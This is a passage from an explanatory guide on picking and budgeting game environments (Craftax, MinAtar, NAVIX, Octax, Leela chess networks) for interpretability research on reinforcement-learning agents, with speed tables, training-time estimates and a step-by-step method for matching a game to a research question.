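JAX, a programming library, can get around this by compiling the game itself to run on the GPU. The program stores thousands of games in large arrays, and each instruction updates all of them together. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used JAX to rebuild an older game, Crafter, and then extended it into a harder game, also called Craftax. On one RTX 4090, with 4,096 games in parallel, Craftax ran at 266,961 steps per second, including the time the agent spent learning. The original Crafter ran at 1,580 on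 the same machine.

Games need some redesign to run this way. When different copies of a game need different calculations, the GPU generally does all of them for every copy and throws away the results it doesn't need. This is especially wasteful for resets, because Craftax has to generate a new world with nine floors whenever an episode ends. The usual approach would generate a world for every copy at every step and discard over 99 per cent of those worlds.

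Matthews and colleagues instead generate one world for every 16 copies and give the worlds to whichever copies need them. With 1,024 copies and an average episode of 200 steps, about five episodes end at each step. Some copies would have to share a world if more than 64 episodes ended at the same step, but the chance of that is less than one in 10 billion. The change made Craftax about twice as fast.

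Moving the game to the GPU helps only if the game was taking up much of the time. Young and Tian (2019), in *MinAtar*, measured about 0.03 milliseconds per frame for the game, compared with 5 milliseconds for everything together when the network ran on a GPU. If the game takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/k).

Here p is 0.006, so even an infinitely fast game would save only 0.6 per cent. Most of the time goes to the network, and the way to reduce that time is to process observations from many games at once. Pignatelli, Lange and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about *NAVIX*, their GPU version of MiniGrid. They turned off parallel games and found that parallelism had contributed most of the improvement.

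### How the suites compare

The table also includes Octax (Radji, Michel and Piteau, 2026), which runs arcade games written for CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s.

| Suite | What the agent observes | Episode length | Hidden information | Published speed | Training time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinAtar | 10×10 grid with a channel for each type of object | Usually until the player dies; 2,500 frames in Freeway | Timing of movements and current difficulty, except in Breakout | 125–200 frames per second with learning | 12–14 hours (P100) |
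| MiniGrid, in NAVIX | Nearby squares, direction and a written mission | Limit set by the task | Everything outside the agent's view | 45 times MiniGrid, for the game alone | 15 minutes for a week's work, as claimed |
| Craftax | 8,268 numbers for a 9×11 area and the agent's condition | Usually hundreds of steps; at most 100,000 | The rest of the map and the effects of potions | 266,961 steps per second with learning | About an hour for 1 billion steps (RTX 4090) |
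| Octax | Last four frames of a 64×32 black-and-white screen | Until the game is over; one game never ends | Depends on the game | 350,000 steps per second for the game alone | 65 minutes for 5 million steps, with 24 runs sharing an A100 |

The speeds aren't directly comparable, because some include learning and others don't. Radji and colleagues measured 350,000 steps per second on an RTX 3090 with an agent that always took the same action. When they trained agents on an A100, 24 runs together reached about 30,800 steps per second. Memory limits how many games can run in parallel. Each copy of an Octax game needs about 2 megabytes, so 8,192 copies use about 16 of the RTX 3090's 24 gigabytes.

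Pignatelli and colleagues give several figures for NAVIX's speed advantage, from over 10 times to over a million times. Cutting a week to 15 minutes is a speedup of only 672 times. The figure of 45 times is the easiest to interpret because they state that they measured it by running eight games in parallel for 1,000 steps, without training an agent.

NAVIX also changes the reward. In MiniGrid, an agent that finishes at step t of a possible T earns

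1 − 0.9(t + 1)/T,

so it earns more for finishing quickly. NAVIX pays 1 whenever the agent finishes, because most training methods assume that the reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on how many steps have passed. The change is sensible, but anyone repeating a MiniGrid study in NAVIX would be training on a slightly different task. An agent trained on the original reward may have learned to keep track of time, and one trained in NAVIX has less reason to.

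Pgx is a JAX library of board games, including chess, shogi, Go and backgammon. Training an AlphaZero-style agent can take a lot of compute even when the game itself runs fast, because tree search uses the network many times for each move. Suppose a small-board game lasts 40 moves and the search evaluates 100 positions per move. Training on 25,000 games, as in the 4×5 chess study, would then take 100 million network evaluations for only a million moves.

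### A budget for the Sokoban agent

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues examined trained for 250 million steps. At the speed of Craftax, this would take

250,000,000 / 266,961 ≈ 936 seconds,

or about 16 minutes. The next table repeats the calculation for other speeds that include learning. The last column is for 30 runs, enough to test six versions of the training with five seeds each.

| Source of the speed | Steps per second | One run | 30 runs |
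|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax (RTX 4090) | 266,961 | 16 minutes | 8 hours |
| Octax (A100, all runs together) | 30,800 | 2.3 hours | 2.8 days |
| Procgen (RTX 4090) | 7,638 | 9 hours | 11 days |
| Crafter (RTX 4090) | 1,580 | 44 hours | 55 days |

A group with one GPU could run the experiment overnight at the first speed but would need nearly two months at the last. Jumanji, another JAX library, has a GPU version of Sokoban, but a Sokoban agent might not train as fast as the Craftax agents. Those mostly used simple fully connected layers, whereas the Sokoban agent has convolutional layers and a memory, which may take longer to compute.

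Published speeds can also be higher than a group will get in practice. Matthews and colleagues measured the fastest speed each game could reach on their machine. At their speed for Procgen, the 200 million steps that Langosco and colleagues used would take about 7 hours, but the real runs took about 30, with a different network and hardware. A group can get a much better estimate by timing a million steps with its own agent on its own graphics card.

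Board size is a poor predictor of how many steps an agent needs to learn a game. Box-World is a small gridworld in which the agent has to open locked boxes in the right order, and a wrong choice can use up a key it needs. *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) cites earlier agents that needed between 200 million and 1.4 billion steps to learn it, because random moves rarely reach the solution. At Crafter's speed, 1.4 billion steps would take ten days.

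Examining the trained Sokoban agent takes few computing resources by comparison. Its cell state holds 6,144 numbers, so storing it for 100,000 positions takes about 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

### What a simpler game leaves out

MinAtar simplifies perception. In an Atari game, the agent has to find the ball among 160×210 pixels. MinAtar gives the ball its own channel and marks its previous position in another, so the agent can tell from a single frame which way it is moving. A researcher can't use MinAtar to study how an agent learns to recognise a ball, because the input already identifies it. The agent also can't mistake one object for another that looks similar, as the Minecraft agent may have done with the villager under the leaves.

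Replacing pixels with symbolic observations is worthwhile for studying plans or memory. Matthews and colleagues found that Craftax runs about ten times faster with symbolic observations, and they argue that pixels add little to the study of exploration or memory.

The way an agent sees a task can still affect what it learns. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent to find objects in MiniGrid, then used parts of its network to initialize another agent that learned the same task in three dimensions. Compared with starting from random weights, transferring only the part that estimates values raised the total reward during training by about 4 per cent on average, and transferring only the part that chooses actions lowered it by about 9 per cent, although the results varied widely. Findings about how an agent chooses its moves on a flat grid may therefore not apply to an agent that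 solves the same task from a first-person view.

A simple game doesn't guarantee a simple network either. Norton trained agents on Atari games with image layers that had random, fixed weights, and counted how many of the 64 neurons in the next layer were active. The count was 1 to 3 for a deterministic version of Pong, 17 to 26 for Breakout and 42 for Space Invaders. When he trained the image layers as usual, between 52 and 64 neurons were active in all three games. The count therefore reflected the game's complexity only when the image layers were fixed, which is unusual, and an ordinary Pong agent may be no easier to interpret than a Space Invaders agent.

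Norton also reports that the Pong agents get the worst possible score when their active neurons are set to zero. This adds little to the counts, because the other neurons produce almost no output, so zeroing the active ones removes nearly all of the layer's output.

Games without hidden information remove the need for memory. Craftax has an especially useful form of hidden information. It randomly reassigns the effects of its potions in every episode, so an agent has to drink a potion to find out what its colour means. The researcher knows the assignment and can train a probe to predict it before and after the agent drinks. If the probe succeeds only afterwards, the agent has probably stored something it learned during the episode. This test still needs a control, because the agent's health may reveal the effect even if the agent doesn't remember the colour.

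Long episodes don't necessarily teach an agent to plan far ahead. Matthews and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in some of their Craftax experiments, and at that rate a reward 500 steps away is worth

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

of its full value. The agent has almost no direct reason to prepare for it, even if the episode can last 100,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same reward keeps about 61 per cent of its value.

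In harder games, the agent may not become good enough to be worth studying. After a billion steps, the Craftax agents had mastered most of the basic tasks but made no progress on the two hardest groups of tasks. They hardly ever reached the second underground floor. Training one type of agent for 10 billion steps barely helped. If a researcher found no long plans in these agents, it could be because the agents had never learned to play the part of the game that requires such plans.

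In the table's suites, the agent usually plays alone or against characters that follow fixed rules. These games can't show how an agent represents an opponent that is also learning. Board games with self-play can, but they make experiments harder to control, because changing one agent's training also changes its opponent and the positions both learn from.

### When a game is too narrow

The original Atari games always start in the same state and respond the same way to the same actions. An agent can therefore succeed by repeating a fixed series of moves, and Nanda thought such agents too simple to be interesting. Young and Tian reduce this risk in MinAtar by making the game repeat the agent's previous action 10 per cent of the time, instead of the one it chose, and by making some objects appear in random places.

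A more serious risk is that an agent trained on too few levels may not learn any features a person could recognise. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) tested this by training CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels. The agents' features became more interpretable as the number of levels grew.

A likely explanation is that an agent trained on only a few levels can learn each one separately. It might recognise a level from a crate near the start and know that it should jump twice and then wait. A feature for that crate would help the agent but look meaningless to a person. The agent needs more of these tricks as the number of levels grows, while a feature that detects enemies works in all of them. With enough levels, learning the general feature becomes easier than learning each level separately.

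The number of training levels can affect tests of interpretability methods. Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on an agent that has seen only 100 levels and can't make sense of the features. The autoencoder may be poor, or the agent may not have learned any clear concepts. Repeating the test on an agent trained with 100,000 levels would help to separate these explanations. But results from one game can't establish how many levels another game needs, and what counts as "interpretable" depends partly on who is judging.

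The number of levels is also a crude measure of variety. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent didn't learn to go for the coin even after training on 100,000 levels, because the coin's position never varied. The levels have to vary in whatever the researcher wants the agent to distinguish.

A simple check is to compare the agent's performance on its training levels with its performance on new ones. If it does much worse on the new levels, it has probably memorised a good deal. The 30-run budget would allow a more thorough experiment, with six training-set sizes and five seeds for each. The researcher could then see how many levels are needed for the same features to appear in every seed.

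### Using networks that others have trained

A group that can't afford to train a strong agent may be able to download one. A year after their study of miniature chess, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) returned to the full-size board in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, using networks from Leela Chess Zero. Volunteers for that project generate the self-play games on their own computers. The project has published a family of networks with the same design as AlphaZero, including checkpoints from training.

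Hammersborg and Strümke chose 12 checkpoints, with more of them from early in training, when the network changes fastest. They programmed eight concepts, such as check and doubled pawns, and added a set of random labels as a control. For each of these nine sets of labels, at every checkpoint and block of layers, they trained two probes with different weight penalties and reported the better score. With 20 blocks, this comes to 4,320 probes, all trained without self-play.

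The paper describes its results as strikingly similar to those for AlphaZero, but it compares the plots by eye and does not calculate how closely they agree. As in AlphaZero, concepts about pawns were easier to read in the earlier layers. Check was the first concept to become strong, followed by threats to either player's queen.

In the 4×5 chess agent, the signal for check stayed weak throughout training. A researcher who had studied only that agent might have wrongly concluded that networks trained on full-size chess also make little use of the concept. The networks for the two games also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the smaller board was responsible.

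A group couldn't run Hammersborg and Strümke's second experiment on a downloaded network. To find out which pieces their chess network needs to choose a move, they put a second network in front of it. The second network gives each piece a probability of staying visible, then hides pieces from the chess network at random according to those probabilities. Training rewards the pair for choosing good moves while showing as few pieces as possible.

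This only works if the two networks learn together, and training a full-size chess network from scratch would have taken too many games, so Hammersborg and Strümke trained a new network to imitate the original's move probabilities. The results apply to this copy, which may rely on different pieces from the original even when it chooses the same move.

The copy also seems to have learned to guess where hidden pieces are. In one puzzle, the black king had a low probability of staying visible, although the aim was to checkmate it. When the researchers moved the king to a less usual square, the probability rose. They suggest that the network had assumed the king was in its normal place. Information could also get through because the second network sees the whole board, and the pattern of visible squares could reveal where a hidden piece stands. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that the method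 may sometimes disguise information instead of removing it.

A group that downloads a network has no control over how it was trained, so it can't test the effect of changing the reward or the variety of positions. It can use the Leela checkpoints to study when a concept appears, but the number of games between checkpoints varies, so Hammersborg and Strümke could not match them to particular stages of AlphaZero's training. A published network usually comes from a single run, without repeats from other seeds. The group can still make its own untrained version, with random weights, as a baseline.

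These Leela networks take the current position and the seven before it as input, so a researcher who edits a position for a patching experiment also has to decide what the earlier ones should be. Different histories may lead the network to choose different moves. The networks' activations also take more storage. Saving the output of all 20 blocks for 100,000 positions would take about 130 gigabytes, roughly 50 times as much as the Sokoban agent's cell state, although working on one block at a time can avoid this.

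An important advantage of sharing networks is that different groups can check one another's work, as they did in the three studies of look-ahead in Leela. Small agents can be shared too. Mini and colleagues compared 13 maze networks that differed in where the cheese could be during training. Training such a set would take about 390 GPU hours, at about 30 hours per network, but anyone who downloads it can study the effect of that one change with very little compute.

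### Choosing a game from the question

Choosing a game first and then looking for something to study in it can easily lead to a question that the game can't answer. It is safer to work in this order:

1. Write down the question, along with a result that would count as a "no". If no result would, a different game won't help.
2. List what the agent has to face for the question to arise. This might be hidden information, an opponent, a long delay before the reward, or pixels. Leave out everything else.
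3. Look for a published network that already meets these conditions. If the question is about what a finished network does, that may be enough. If it is about the effect of training, the group will need its own agents.
4. Choose the smallest game that has everything on the list and lets a program compute the labels. If possible, the program should also be able to find the best moves.
5. Try a trivial strategy. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, Norton notes that pressing "up" all the time earns about 65 per cent of the best score. An agent could do fairly well there without learning anything about the cars.
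6. Vary whatever the question is about, and keep some levels for testing.
7. Time the agent on the available card, then multiply by the number of steps, seeds and versions. Allow at least as much time again for tuning and failed runs.
8. Train one agent and check that it plays well before paying for the rest.

Some common questions lead to fairly clear first choices:

| Question | What the game needs | First choice |
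|---|---|---|
| Does the agent look several moves ahead? | Moves it can't undo | Sokoban |
| Which of two goals did it learn? | An object that the researcher can move separately from other cues | A maze |
| How does it remember what it can no longer see? | A limited view | MiniGrid, then Craftax |
| Does it mistake one object for another? | Pixels | Procgen or Octax |
| Does a concept appear in every seed? | Exact labels and cheap training | Small-board chess or Hex |
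| What does a very strong player represent? | More training than the group can afford | A published Leela network |

Suppose a group studying memory wants to know whether an agent still represents a key's position after the key goes out of view. The game must limit the agent's view and make the agent come back for the key, but it doesn't need an opponent or pixel input, so a MiniGrid task is enough. The key must appear in many different places, and the agent must sometimes have to take a detour before returning to it. Otherwise, the agent could just learn where keys usually are.

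Suppose the group plans four versions of the task, with five seeds each and 100 million steps per run. That is 2 billion steps, which would take 18 hours at the speed of the Octax training runs. Tuning and failed runs might double this to a day and a half. If pixels slowed training as much as they do in Craftax, the same plan would take about 15 days. Training two agents instead of 20 would bring the time back down to a day and a half, but the group couldn't then tell whether a difference between the two came from the task or from the seed.
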